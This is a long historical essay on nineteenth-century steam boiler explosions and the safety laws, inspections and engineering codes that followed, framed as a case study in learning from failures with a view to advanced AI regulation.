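# When safety can be learned from failures before a catastrophe: boiler explosions and advanced AI

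## How safety is learned from failures, and why boilers burst

Learning from failure is one of the main ways people have made technologies safer. Some machines break and do harm, investigators find out why, and makers and lawmakers change how people build and run the rest. The steam boiler is a well-documented case. Boilers drove the mills, mines, ships and railways of the nineteenth century, and they often exploded. Edward Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) lists the 1,046 explosions he knew of from 1800 to 1866, which killed 4,076 people. Marten, chief engineer of a company that inspected and insured boilers in the English Midlands, thought engineers needed such records the way lawyers need precedents.

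Boilers eventually became much safer. Whether advanced AI (systems that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, or more) could become safe in the same way depends on what made learning from failures work for boilers and whether AI failures are similar in those respects.

### The learning loop

The method is a loop of six steps. People use a technology; it fails; somebody who can act detects the failure; somebody diagnoses the cause; somebody changes the design, upkeep or operating rules; and other makers and users adopt the change. The loop starts again when people use the changed technology. If any step does not happen, the learning stops there.

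Marten recorded cases in which learning from failures stopped at different steps. At Aberaman in Wales, two boilers exploded together in 1864 after water from iron mines had eaten into their plates for about eight years. People had seen the corrosion but thought it too slight to matter, so detection never led to a correct diagnosis. In other cases, people didn't adopt a known fix. Many boilers had a large tube running through them to hold the fire, and the pressure around the tube could crush it. Iron rings fitted round the tube made it strong enough. Yet Marten knew of rows of boilers in which one tube after another collapsed for want of rings, while the people responsible still believed rings were unnecessary. Findings could also fail to spread. According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), American experimenters disproved several popular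 theories of explosions in the 1830s, but their report came out in only 500 copies besides a journal version, and confusion about the causes lasted another decade.

A failure is an event in which a technology does harm or leaves its intended limits. A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm and did not. Marten described one in a boiler with an oval shell, which rested on a brick wall with flues too narrow for anyone to enter. A leak was found only because the boiler nearly ran empty when the pumps stopped for a short time. Over about three years, corrosion had eaten holes in the bottom plate where it touched the wall, and only the stays (iron braces across the inside) had kept the boiler from exploding. An explosion would have revealed the same corrosion but done far more harm. A catastrophe is a failure so large that society cannot recover from it, or would not accept it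 as a way to learn.

Four conditions determine whether the loop can run. Failures are observable when someone able to act on them can detect them soon enough to matter. They are attributable when investigators can diagnose a cause specific enough to correct. They are frequent when there are enough of them for people to see patterns and tell whether a remedy works, so that they can choose the right change and others have reason to adopt it. They are bounded when even the worst case leaves people able to learn and try again.

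### High-pressure steam

A steam boiler is a closed vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. Steam takes up far more room than water, so pressure builds up inside. A pipe carries the steam to an engine, where it drives a piston. The engines that James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton sold in the late eighteenth century made little use of that pressure, because they condensed the steam to create a vacuum and atmospheric pressure provided most of the force on the piston. In a 1992 paper on steam engines and software, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), the computer scientist Nancy Leveson put the steam pressure in these engines at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi).

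Stronger steam could do more work in a smaller and cheaper engine. Francis Trevithick's *Life of Richard Trevithick* (1872) compares Watt's engines with one that his father Richard, a Cornish mining engineer, rebuilt in 1799. After losses, each square inch of piston delivered about 8.5 pounds of force in a Watt engine and 12 in the rebuilt one. By 1802 Richard Trevithick was running an engine at 50 to 145 psi without a condenser. He wrote that one of his small engines raised 14 million pounds of water by one foot for each bushel of coal, while Boulton and Watt's 20-inch engines had raised no more than 10 million in trials. Neither Trevithick was a neutral witness, since Richard was competing with Watt, but the American market also moved to high pressure. According to Langlois and colleagues, builders on the Mississippi and its tributaries settled on a crude high-pressure engine because fuel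 was plentiful there, while capital and skilled labour were scarce.

Watt refused to build such engines because he thought the risk of explosion was unacceptable. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England designed engines that pushed the piston with steam alone. Watt campaigned against them. In a letter written late in life and reproduced in Today in Science History's *Richard Trevithick Quotes*, Trevithick recalled Watt's remark that he "deserved hanging for bringing into use the high-pressure engine". Watt was protecting his business as well as the public, and Trevithick accused his firm of spreading false reports of accidents, but Watt was right about the danger. Leveson concluded that his campaign and some well-publicised accidents slowed the adoption of high-pressure steam in England but could not stop it, because other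 engineers, many of them poorly trained, were willing to take the risk.

The first high-pressure boiler to explode was one of Trevithick's, at Greenwich in 1803, and he carried out most of the learning loop himself, starting with a visit to the site. The boy in charge of the engine had gone to catch eels and left a labourer to mind it. The labourer saw the engine running too fast and stopped it, but he left in place a spanner that held down the lever of the safety valve, which lets steam out when the pressure climbs too high. With the engine stopped and the valve held shut, the steam could not escape, and the boiler burst, killing four people. Trevithick also noted that the boiler had become red hot the Sunday before, which had burnt its joints. In a letter of 1 October 1803 he resolved to fit two valves in future, with a mercury gauge that would blow out and release the steam if a valve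 stuck, and never again to let the fire touch cast iron. He was still not quite sure of his diagnosis, and closed by asking whether gas could have burst the engine.

Trevithick then proposed locking the safety valve away from the enginemen, and he put a lead plug in the boiler wall that would melt and let the steam escape if the water ran low, according to Grace's Guide. Other makers adopted valves and plugs under public pressure, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson gave two reasons: engineers did not yet understand what happened inside a boiler, and they had designed their safety devices for careful, competent operators, while the real operators had little training and could get more work done by overriding the devices.

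### Why boilers burst

Marten could not assign a cause to 397 of his 1,046 explosions, and he warned that many of the causes he did assign were probably wrong. He divided the remaining 649 roughly as follows.

| Cause | Explosions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corrosion, worn-out boilers, deteriorated plates or rivets | 145 | 22% |
| Excess pressure, from wedged or overweighted safety valves or other carelessness | 137 | 21% |
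| Faulty construction, missing stays, neglected repairs | 125 | 19% |
| Collapse of internal tubes, mostly from weakness | 119 | 18% |
| Low water, scale on the plates, or flame reaching metal above the water line | 114 | 18% |
| Outside causes such as lightning or fire | 9 | 1% |

In all of these, the metal first gives way at one place. A small hole in sound plate may only let off steam, but a longer tear tends to spread. Water under pressure stays liquid well above its ordinary boiling point, so when the shell opens and the pressure drops, much of the water turns to steam almost at once. This steam tears the boiler apart and throws the pieces. A large boiler full of hot water therefore stored a lot of energy. Marten observed that this stored energy also made the engine run steadily, which is why owners preferred large boilers.

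Low water is dangerous because water cools the iron over the fire. If the level falls below the top of the fire tube, the exposed metal overheats and softens. Steamboats were prone to this because their feed pumps ran off the main drive shaft. When a boat stopped at a landing, the pumps stopped too, while the fires went on burning. Langlois and colleagues report that explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks, and that a separately driven pump, the "doctor", came into wide use only shortly before 1852. River engineers had long known that low water and explosions went together, but they did not know why. Mineral scale could also make the iron overheat, by keeping water off it. In a boiler at Dudley that had gone six weeks without cleaning, the scale lay 3 inches deep, and the iron beneath it overheated, bulged and thinned from half an inch to about a sixteenth of an inch.

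Marten feared corrosion more than any other cause, since nobody can thicken a plate again once it has thinned. It often happened out of sight. The owners of one set of boilers covered them with ashes to keep the heat in, and rain, leaks and the ashes made the tops dangerously thin in under two years.

Other boilers were weak from the start. Some makers used brittle iron. Others punched rivet holes that did not line up, forced them into alignment with a steel tool, and filled the gaps with bad rivets, so the shell was under strain before anyone lit a fire.

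Leveson noted that owners and operators took most of the blame for explosions and designers took little. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* (1869) likewise traced a very large share to carelessness and mismanagement. Marten's figures only partly support this. Wear, excess pressure and low water together account for 396 of his 649 cases, but faulty construction and weak tubes account for 244, most of which no fireman could have prevented.

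### The stress in a boiler wall

A simple formula shows how much room for error a boiler had. In a cylinder whose wall is thin compared with its width:

stress = pressure × radius ÷ wall thickness

The formula comes from picturing a ring of the shell, one inch long, cut into two halves. The steam pushes the halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the diameter. The wall resists at the two cuts, each with an area equal to the wall's thickness, and dividing the force by their combined area gives the formula. The same reasoning applied to the ends of the cylinder gives half as much stress, so the seams that run lengthwise carry twice the load of those that run round the boiler. Marten found that plain cylindrical boilers generally opened first along a lengthwise seam, over the fire.

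Under the standard in the steamboat law that the U.S. Congress passed in 1852, a new boiler 42 inches across, with plates a quarter of an inch thick, could work at up to 110 psi. Boilers on the western rivers typically had these dimensions. The radius is 21 inches, so the stress in the plates is 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25 = 9,240 psi.

William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer and boiler-maker, tore wrought-iron plates apart with a weighted lever and found an average strength of 52,486 psi (*An Experimental Inquiry into the Strength of Wrought-Iron Plates*, 1850). He also showed that riveted joints were weaker than the plate, mainly because the rivet holes remove metal. Many of his contemporaries had assumed that a well-riveted joint was stronger because it had a double thickness of metal. For practical use, he put a joint with two rows of rivets at 70 per cent of the plate's strength, or about 36,700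 psi, and a joint with one row at 56 per cent, or about 29,400 psi.

A new western boiler with single-riveted seams thus worked at a little under a third of its breaking stress and should have held up to about 350 psi. This assumes average iron, good workmanship and a cold plate of full thickness. Scientific American's *On Rivets and Riveting* advised keeping the stress in boilers below 9,000 psi, because heat and long use weaken the metal, and the legal standard already allowed slightly more. If corrosion halves the wall to an eighth of an inch, the stress doubles to 18,480 psi. Marten recorded a plate in Sheffield that had thinned to an eighth of an inch in a year and a half. At a sixteenth of an inch the stress is 36,960 psi, more than a single-riveted seam can hold, and the boiler bursts at its ordinary working pressure even if every valve works.

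A blocked safety valve reduces the safety margin by letting the pressure rise, which happens faster than the boiler weakens. According to a biography on Electric Scotland, Fairbairn tested a locomotive boiler and judged that it would burst at 300 to 350 psi. He then measured how quickly the pressure rose with the fire kept up and the safety valve shut, and found that it would have reached the bursting point in about half an hour.

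### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson wrote her 1992 paper while engineers were giving computers control of reactors, aircraft and medical machines, and she used the history of boilers to argue for caution. Steam engineers had learned a great deal about engines but knew little about the boilers that supplied their steam. She argued that computer hardware had similarly advanced faster than the methods for writing reliable software.

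She also saw a parallel in safety devices. Valves and lead plugs had worked less well than hoped because their designers were guessing at what caused explosions. In a popular software safeguard, separate teams write versions of the same program and the computer uses the majority answer. This works only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had cast doubt on that. Her clearest example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Its designers relied on software instead of the usual hardware interlocks, and added hardware safety devices only after a series of massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

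Leveson called the learning loop trial and error. Engineers study accidents, correct what went wrong, and gradually write the corrections into standards and codes. She accepted that this works, but judged it "a very slow way to accumulate knowledge". The history of steam supports her judgment, since half a century passed between the first high-pressure engines and the American steamboat law of 1852. She also contrasted boilers with newer computer-controlled systems, some of which could destroy life and the environment on a large scale, and wrote that "even a few accidents may be disastrous in these systems".

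Each warning makes the other more serious, because learning slowly from failures takes many failures, and a society that can withstand only a few will not learn enough that way. Leveson proposed getting the knowledge in other ways, by testing safety methods experimentally before relying on them, building up the underlying science, and keeping designs simple, with complexity added only as experience grows. She contrasted a Canadian reactor shutdown system of about 6,000 lines of code, which its engineers could check thoroughly, with a British one of 100,000 lines, which was beyond the best checking techniques of the time. She wanted to make the technology safe rather than hold it back as Watt had tried to do. Her model was Elihu Thomson, an electrical inventor of the 1880s who thought high-voltage current was too dangerous as it stood and worked on devices to make it safe.

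The history of boilers supports her warnings more than it supports this remedy. As she acknowledged, accidents drove advances in the science of boilers, including the American experiments of the 1830s. Engineers could have done those experiments before the explosions began, but nobody paid for them until many people had died.

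## Steamboat explosions and the American laws of 1838, 1852 and 1871

In the United States the worst boiler explosions happened on steamboats, where one explosion could kill more than a hundred people. These explosions led Congress to pass the first federal safety law in 1838, strengthen it in 1852 and rewrite it in 1871. Each law was based on what legislators believed people had learned from the explosions so far.

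### The toll on the rivers

In an 1848 report to the Senate, the Commissioner of Patents counted 233 steamboat explosions since 1816, which killed about 2,560 people. Langlois and colleagues cite the historian Louis Hunter's later estimate of about 3,270 deaths over the same years. Even on the lower figure, steamboat explosions killed an average of 11 people each, compared with about four per explosion in Marten's records.

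Explosions were rarer than other accidents but much deadlier. The Senate Committee on Commerce reported in March 1840 that 41 accidents had occurred on the western rivers during 1839. Snags (sunken trees) caused 21 and explosions only four, but the explosions killed 39 of the 46 people who died.

Congress usually acted after a single disaster. When the Aetna exploded in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13 people, the House considered a bill to investigate outlawing high-pressure boilers but did not pass it. In 1830 the Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis, killing about 60 people, and the government then paid for the boiler experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. A bill of 1832 would have set up federally funded inspections and stopped crews from building up steam at a landing without enough water in the boilers, but it also failed.

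The explosion of the Moselle, reputed to be the fastest boat on the western rivers, finally produced a law. According to White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, another boat had recently come close to matching its speed, and the captain wanted to protect its reputation. As the Moselle left Cincinnati on 25 April 1838, onlookers thought the steam looked unusually high, and one man had already left the boat in protest at the lack of care. Moments later all four boilers exploded together. White gives the number of dead as 81, the Senate committee as 120, and Langlois and colleagues as 151. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, puts the killed and missing at about 150, out of 260 to 280 passengers.

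The next day the mayor of Cincinnati held a public meeting and called on Congress to intervene. The Senate had already passed a bill that year at President Van Buren's urging, and the House now passed it too. White argues that Americans feared this kind of sudden, random death but had not changed their minds about government regulation in general. Hunter had similarly concluded that the shock of disasters close to home moved legislators more than any calculation of total losses.

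### The law of 1838

Opponents of regulation argued that owners would look after safety in their own interest, and that captains and engineers had their own lives at stake. The Senate committee later rejected both arguments. Owners ran their boats through agents, who might take high dividends as the best proof of good management. Insurance reduced the owner's risk but not the passengers', and engineers who lived with danger stopped noticing it.

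The U.S. *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law on 7 July 1838. Every six months an inspector had to examine a boat's boilers and give his opinion on whether they were "sound and fit for use". The act contained no test, pressure limit or standard of construction to guide that opinion. Federal district judges appointed the inspectors, whose only pay for the work was $5 per inspection from the boat's owner. Owners also had to employ "experienced and skilful engineers", a term the act did not define.

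Congress relied heavily on punishment after accidents. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. If a passenger injured in an explosion sued, the court had to presume that the owner or crew was negligent unless the owner could show otherwise. According to Langlois and colleagues, few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

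Inspections were also weak. The Senate committee found that some inspectors had issued certificates without going on board, taking the master's word that all was well, and the law set no penalty for this. Inspectors "seldom, if ever" tested boilers with water pressure, because the act did not require it.

One rule probably made explosions more likely. It required a boat's master to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, to keep the pressure down. But the feed pump stopped too, so the water lost as steam was not replaced. The committee recognised this danger but got part of the explanation wrong. The Franklin Institute's experiments had already shown that adding water to overheated steam lowers the pressure, but the committee believed that water spraying up into such steam would flash into more steam and burst the boiler. Its remedy of keeping the pump running at landings was still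 right, because it kept the metal over the fire covered with water.

The committee proposed most of what a working system would need. It wanted inspectors to license engineers and to test boilers twice a year with water at three times the working pressure, and it wanted inspectors punished for false certificates. It also wanted a second safety valve that the engineer could open but not hold shut, and gauges that passengers could read. It pointed to France, which had detailed rules and very few accidents.

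Congress took another twelve years to act on most of this. In 1843 the U.S. Congress's *Act to modify the act* set up a board of three examiners to test inventions for preventing explosions and to report on whether water pressure was the best way to test a boiler. In February 1848 a committee reported another bill to supplement the 1838 law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 254*. Knowledge spread faster than Congress legislated. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of the Commissioner of Patents' report, which quoted at length from the Franklin Institute's findings. Until then, those findings had reached few river engineers.

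### The law of 1852

The final push for a new law came when the Henry Clay burned on the Hudson on 28 July 1852, killing at least 70 people. (*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* mistakenly calls the fire an explosion.) Congress passed the law 33 days later. Boilers had also kept exploding, though how many people they killed is uncertain. An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, gives more than 700 deaths in seven explosions during the eight months before the act. That is hard to reconcile with the figures of Langlois and colleagues, which imply about 16 explosions and 240 deaths on the western rivers in the whole of 1852.

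The U.S. Congress now replaced the inspector's unguided opinion with rules. The most important rule required a proof test, which loads a device beyond its working level to reveal weakness before use. Before a boiler entered service, and once a year afterwards, inspectors filled it with cold water and pumped up the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so the full boiler stored little energy, and a weak one would leak or tear instead of exploding. For a high-pressure boiler, the test pressure had to be one and a half times the working pressure. The standard 42-inch boiler with quarter-inch plates was limited to 110 psi, so it had to withstand 165 psi. Inspectors rated other boilers by comparing their strength with this standard.

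The formula for the stress in a boiler wall shows roughly which boilers the test could catch. Suppose the standard boiler has single-riveted seams that break at 29,400 psi, the strength Fairbairn's experiments suggest. Under the test pressure, it fails if its wall is thinner than 165 × 21 ÷ 29,400 = 0.118 inches, a little under half the original thickness. At the working pressure of 110 psi, it fails below 0.079 inches. A boiler that only just passed could therefore lose about 0.04 inches more before it burst in service. This margin was useful against slow wear, but rapid corrosion could remove that much metal before the next yearly test. A cold test also gave no protection if the crew later let the water run low.

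The committee's stricter test would have caught more weak boilers, but it might also have damaged sound ones. Three times 110 psi is 330 psi, which puts a stress of 27,720 psi on the same plates, or 94 per cent of what the seams could bear.

Other rules dealt with causes of explosions that the test could not reach:

- **Water supply.** Boats needed enough feed water at all times, "whether such vessel is in motion or not", to keep the level at least four inches above the fire tubes.
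- **Safety valves.** Inspectors could put one valve wholly out of the crew's reach if they thought it necessary. Anyone who deliberately obstructed a valve faced a $200 fine and up to 18 months in prison.
- **Iron.** Makers had to stamp each boiler plate with their name, the place of manufacture and the quality of the iron, so that an inspector could trace a bad plate to its source.
- **Engineers.** Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which inspectors renewed each year and could revoke for negligence or lack of skill.

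The act also changed who the inspectors were and who paid them. Each main port had one inspector for hulls and one for boilers, under nine supervising inspectors whom the President appointed. All of them drew government salaries. Owners still paid for inspection, but the money went to the Treasury, and an inspector who accepted any other fee lost his post.

Several provisions made learning from failures an official duty. Mates, licensed engineers and licensed pilots had to point out defects to inspectors and report accidents that did serious damage and might have endangered life. This covered near misses as well as fatal explosions. The supervising inspectors had to collect statements from experienced people about why boilers exploded and how to prevent it, and the Treasury had to pass these on to Congress with proposals for further laws.

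The act left gaps. It applied only to boats that carried passengers, and it exempted ferries and tugs. At the owners' urging, Congress dropped the rule that an explosion was evidence of negligence. Enforcement also depended on local inspectors. Soon after the act took effect in New York, Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that the inspectors there were not strict enough in making owners comply.

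### Whether the law made boats safer

The historian John Burke gave the best-known account of these laws in 1966. He argued that steamboats were killing more and more people, that owners' self-interest had not protected the public as expected, and that public anger and the advice of scientists and engineers led to increasingly effective regulation. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) takes a similar view and credits the acts of 1838 and 1852 with dramatically reducing explosions and deaths.

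Langlois and colleagues agreed that the 1852 law reduced explosions, but denied that the system was out of control beforehand. The danger of travel depends on exposure, the amount of use over which failures are counted, so they used estimates of how many miles passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers each year. The table gives their explosion rates for selected years, with the numbers of explosions and deaths that those rates imply.

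| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 4 | 0.0795 | 30 |
| 1838 | 594 | 14 | 0.0236 | 282 |
| 1850 | 1,624 | 16 | 0.0099 | 256 |
| 1852 | 2,036 | 16 | 0.0079 | 238 |
| 1853 | 2,295 | 5 | 0.0022 | 10 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 6 | 0.0022 | 111 |

The rate fell by 90 per cent between 1825 and 1852, before the second law took effect. But travel grew about fortyfold in the same period, so the number of explosions rose. This explains much of the disagreement with Burke. A newspaper reader in 1850 saw about as many disasters as in 1838, and so had good reason to think that nothing had improved, even though a passenger on a given journey was much less likely to die in an explosion.

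Langlois and colleagues gave several explanations for the earlier improvement. Craftsmen kept making small changes to machinery, wrought iron replaced brittle cast iron in the ends of boilers, and clearer glass made it practical to see the water level through a gauge. They also suggested that ownership had become concentrated in fewer hands, giving each owner more reason to supervise the crew. Their evidence for this is weak, because the share of boats with five or more owners rose from 24 per cent in 1830 to 32 per cent in 1840 before falling to 14 per cent in 1860.

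To separate the effect of the law from the existing trend, they fitted a regression, a formula that relates one quantity to several others, to the 36 years from 1825 to 1860:

log(explosion rate) = a + b × year + c × log(age of fleet) + d × log(people per boat) + r × law

The variable "law" is 0 up to 1852 and 1 from 1853. This matches the act, most of which took effect at the main western ports on 1 January 1853. The age of the fleet is a proxy for boiler wear, and the number of people per boat is a proxy for crowding. The coefficient r measures how far the rate after 1852 was below what the other variables would predict.

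They estimated r at −1.049. Because the equation uses natural logarithms, this multiplies the expected rate by e to the power −1.049, or 0.35, which means about 65 per cent fewer explosions than the trend implied. The published statistics give a wide 95 per cent range for this reduction, from roughly 34 to 81 per cent. They tried a similar variable for the 1838 law, but it was never significant, which fits the Senate committee's findings on inspections.

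The timing also suggests that the 1852 law had an effect. The estimated effect was not significant with the break set at 1848 or 1850, and it was weaker with the break set at 1854 or 1856. A second model, designed for counts of events, also showed a significant reduction after 1852.

They also projected the pre-law pattern forward to 1860. Combined with their travel figures, this projection gives about 131 explosions in the eight years after the law, compared with the 47 that happened. The gap narrowed: in 1853 there were 77 per cent fewer explosions than projected, and in 1860 there were 42 per cent fewer. If the projection is right, boats would have taken roughly another decade to become as safe without the law.

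These numbers are best treated as approximate because the data include only eight years after the law, each with between three and ten explosions. The paper is also a first draft and contains slips. Its travel figures for 1830, apparently the most dangerous year, repeat those for 1828, so the 1830 rate is probably too high. In a further test of whether the pattern changed after 1852, the draft reports a statistic of 5.31, but its own figures yield about 3.9. That is still above the threshold of 2.71, so the conclusion still holds.

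A larger problem is that other things changed at about the same time. The separately driven feed pump had only recently come into wide use and may explain some of the improvement after 1852. The law was partly responsible for the pump's adoption, since it required boilers to have enough water even when the boat was stationary. Comparing passenger boats, which the act covered, with freight and towing boats, which it did not, could have helped to separate the two causes, but Langlois and colleagues did not do this.

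They suggested that the government may have done more for safety by paying for research and spreading the results than by regulating. Their regression does not test this. If the 10,000 copies of 1849 had made a sudden difference, the rate should have dropped around 1850, and they found no significant drop then, though knowledge may well have spread too gradually to show up in the regression. The abrupt fall they did find came when inspectors started testing boilers.

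### The Evans safety guard

The 1852 law combined many remedies, so a fall in explosions does not show that each of them worked. The Evans safety guard is the clearest example of a doubtful remedy. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, reconstructed its history from Treasury correspondence.

In 1850 Cadwallader Evans, a son of the high-pressure steam pioneer Oliver Evans, drew on work at the Franklin Institute to perfect the guard, an automatic device that warned the engineer when a boiler became unsafe. Its central part was a fusible alloy, a mixture of metals that melts at a chosen temperature, so the guard acted as a thermometer with an alarm.

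The guard had enthusiastic supporters, including Captain Thomas Haldeman, who was leaving a wharf at New Orleans in December 1850 when the Knoxville exploded nearby. The blast threw one of its boilers through the cabin of one neighbouring boat and into the ladies' cabin of another. Haldeman wrote that the Knoxville's engineer had refused that day to buy Evans's pamphlet on explosions, saying that he understood his business. Haldeman wanted Congress to make the guard compulsory, and declared that he would stand over boilers fitted with it and defy anyone to blow them up. His account is evidence that the engineer was complacent, but it does not show that the guard would have saved the boat.

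In 1852 Congress required fusible alloys in boilers but did not name Evans's guard. The Treasury, which ran the inspection service, promoted the guard, and by 1855 hundreds of boats had one. Officials saw it as protection against incompetent or careless engineers. The engineers called the guards "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances", and thought that they took away their control over their own machinery. The engineers began to resist openly in 1859, and by the early 1860s the guard had fallen out of use.

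Bernhardt judged that the guard apparently did not work well. One reason may be that the alloy had to be very accurate. The temperature of steam over boiling water rises with its pressure, so a melting alloy could serve as a pressure alarm, but the rise is small, from about 344°F at 110 psi to about 350°F at 120 psi. The act required the alloy in the outer boilers to melt at the highest permitted working pressure, and the alloy in the other boilers at ten pounds more. To distinguish these pressures, an alloy had to melt within a few degrees of its target every time, or it would raise false alarms or melt too late to give a useful warning. The chemist James Booth began his experiments to make an accurate alloy for the Treasury only in 1854, while boats were already fitting the guard.

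The engineers' victory doesn't show whether the guard was useless. People have a motive to dislike a device that exposes their neglect, whether or not it works. We can't tell from the figures of Langlois and colleagues either, because boats carried the guard during most of the years they used to measure the effect of the law. Any benefit or harm from the guard is mixed in with the effects of the yearly tests, the licences and everything else. The Treasury could have fitted guards to some boats and compared them with boats without guards before promoting the device widely, but with about six explosions a year on the western rivers, a clear answer would have taken many years.

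The guard's promoters were right that low water was dangerous and that engineers sometimes missed it, but they wrongly took this as proof that the guard was the right remedy.

### The law of 1871

The main remaining weakness was uneven enforcement. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* traces the next reform to the years after the Sultana exploded in 1865, killing more than 1,700 people. According to the paper, by then people breaking the rules caused more accidents than weak rules did.

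In February 1871 Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life*, which put the inspection service under a supervising inspector-general. He and the supervising inspectors had to meet as a board every year in Washington, review the work of local inspectors and write detailed rules, which had the force of law once the Treasury Secretary approved them. The board could therefore respond to new kinds of failure without waiting for Congress. The act also brought ferries, tugs and freight boats under inspection, and captains and chief mates now needed licences too.

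Some of its provisions addressed problems the Evans guard had raised. Boats could use a safety device only after both the board and the Treasury Secretary had approved it, and nobody with a financial interest in a patented safety device could serve as an inspector. New boilers had to carry a fusible plug of Banca tin, a pure tin that melts at about 450°F, roughly a hundred degrees hotter than steam at 110 psi. Like Trevithick's lead plug, it melted only when the water ran low, so it did not have to measure pressure. To monitor pressure, the act required a recording gauge, locked away from the crew, that registered every time the steam exceeded the limit.

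The rules for building boilers also became more exact. Inspectors had to verify the strength of each plate, and the maker had to stamp it on the plate. In a new single-riveted boiler, the stress at working pressure could not exceed a sixth of the plate's strength. For Fairbairn's average iron, that stress limit is 8,748 psi, which would allow the standard boiler a pressure of about 104 psi, slightly less than the old limit of 110. Boilers made of stronger iron could work at a higher pressure, and double-riveted boilers with drilled holes could work at 20 per cent more. The act also banned forcing misaligned rivet holes into line, a practice that Marten condemned in his records the following year.

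*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* compares the 1838 act with Senate Bill 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. The comparison is based on the important details that both left for others to settle later. The 1871 act suggests that this is not a fault in itself, since Congress left a great many details to the board of supervising inspectors. Under the 1838 act, each inspector decided alone what counted as safe, with no standard to follow and no body to correct him. The 1871 board's members were chosen for their knowledge of steam, and its rules bound every inspector in the country. The California bill would have left its details to a state agency and a new expert board, which makes it closer to the 1871 act than to the 1838 act.

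## Boilers on land: inspection, insurance and engineering codes

The American steamboat laws did not cover boilers on land, and in 1869 Scientific American estimated that there were hundreds of these for every one on the water. It judged that state laws on land boilers amounted to almost nothing. France, Britain and the United States each tried a different way of making land boilers safer. The French government wrote technical rules while the country still had few boilers. British owners paid private inspectors, and Parliament later ordered inquiries into explosions. American owners relied on insurance companies until engineers wrote a code for building boilers.

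### The French rules

France acted before it had suffered an explosion. Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* reports that the country had only about 200 steam engines in the early 1820s. In 1823, having heard about explosions in England and the United States, the Minister of the Interior decided to ban high-pressure engines near homes, which in practice meant banning them from cities. Industrialists objected, partly because these engines used less coal, and the government asked the Academy of Sciences for a compromise.

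The Academy's commission included the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and the physicist André-Marie Ampère. It proposed a safety valve that workers could not reach and two alloy plates that would melt at the temperature of steam at the highest permitted pressure. In each district a state mining engineer checked the boilers, stamped the valves and plates, and made a yearly inspection.

In 1828 the government added a formula for the thinnest wall a boiler could have:

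thickness = 0.018 × diameter × (pressure − 1) + 3

The thickness is in millimetres, the diameter in centimetres and the pressure in atmospheres. Subtracting 1 allows for the air pressing on the boiler from outside. Under the formula for stress in a boiler wall, the first part of the rule limits the stress to about 4,080 psi in a boiler of any size, and the extra 3 millimetres lower it further. The standard boiler in the American law of 1852 was 42 inches across, worked at 110 psi and had plates a quarter of an inch thick. The French formula would have required 0.68 inches (17.4 millimetres) for the same boiler.

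The mining engineers wanted boilers that would still pass a pressure test after long use. If both boilers had single-riveted seams of the strength Fairbairn measured, each would burst at 110 psi once corrosion had thinned its wall to 0.079 inches. The American boiler could lose 0.17 inches of metal before its wall became that thin, and the French one 0.6 inches.

The inspections were weaker than the formula because mining engineers looked only at the outside of a boiler. They could confirm that it had its valve and plates but could not see corrosion inside. A French engineering school's manual of 1830 said the engineers knew little about boilers, and that obeying the rules protected owners in court although most accidents came from poor maintenance. An industrial society in Mulhouse refused to apply the rules strictly, because nobody could check whether a locked valve was sticking. Fressoz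 also found that the mining engineers often blamed workers for explosions, since a boiler in bad condition would have reflected badly on their own inspections.

Some industrialists blamed the rules for slowing French industry. In 1860 British boilers were 30 to 40 per cent cheaper than French ones, but French boiler-makers attributed this to cheaper materials and to larger workshops with more machine tools. The rules may also have encouraged a safer design. The required wall thickness increased with the diameter, so a narrow tube needed much less metal than a wide shell. After 1850 the engineer Julien Belleville developed a boiler that heated water inside narrow tubes, and he advertised it as explosion-proof.

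In 1865, under pressure from industrialists, the French government dropped the thickness formula and the yearly inspection by mining engineers. It kept only the requirements for a second safety valve and a water-level indicator. A decree of 1880 made yearly internal and external inspections compulsory again but did not specify who should carry them out. By the early twentieth century, owners' associations on the British model were inspecting about 30 per cent of French boilers.

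In the 1860s French and British boilers exploded at about the same rate, roughly six a year for every 10,000, even though France had had rules for 40 years and Britain had none for factory boilers. This suggests that thick walls and a brief yearly visit gave France no large advantage over a country with no such rules and some private inspection. The French rules may still have helped, because nobody knows how often French boilers would have exploded without them.

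### Inspection and insurance in Britain

Boiler explosions in Britain became more common as steam power spread. The parliamentary figures in Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* show 13 explosions in the 1820s, 104 in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s, when they killed 710 people. The early figures are almost certainly too low.

Until 1882 the only official inquiry into a factory explosion was a coroner's inquest, which was held only if somebody had died. The jurors and most of the witnesses knew little about boilers, and the verdict was almost always accidental death. Fairbairn complained that people often took this verdict "as a licence for a repetition of neglect". Coroners could call an engineer but often could not pay one. At an Oxford inquest in 1869, the jurors wanted a scientific investigation, but the coroner told them he had no authority to pay for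 it.

Fairbairn proposed regular inspection. In January 1855 he and other steam users in Manchester founded an association, later called the Manchester Steam Users' Association, whose inspectors examined members' boilers and advised on repairs and on saving coal. He hoped the association would remove "any pretence for Government inspection". It refused to offer insurance because its committee thought insured owners would become careless. Few owners joined, and in the 1860s it had fewer than 2,000 boilers under inspection.

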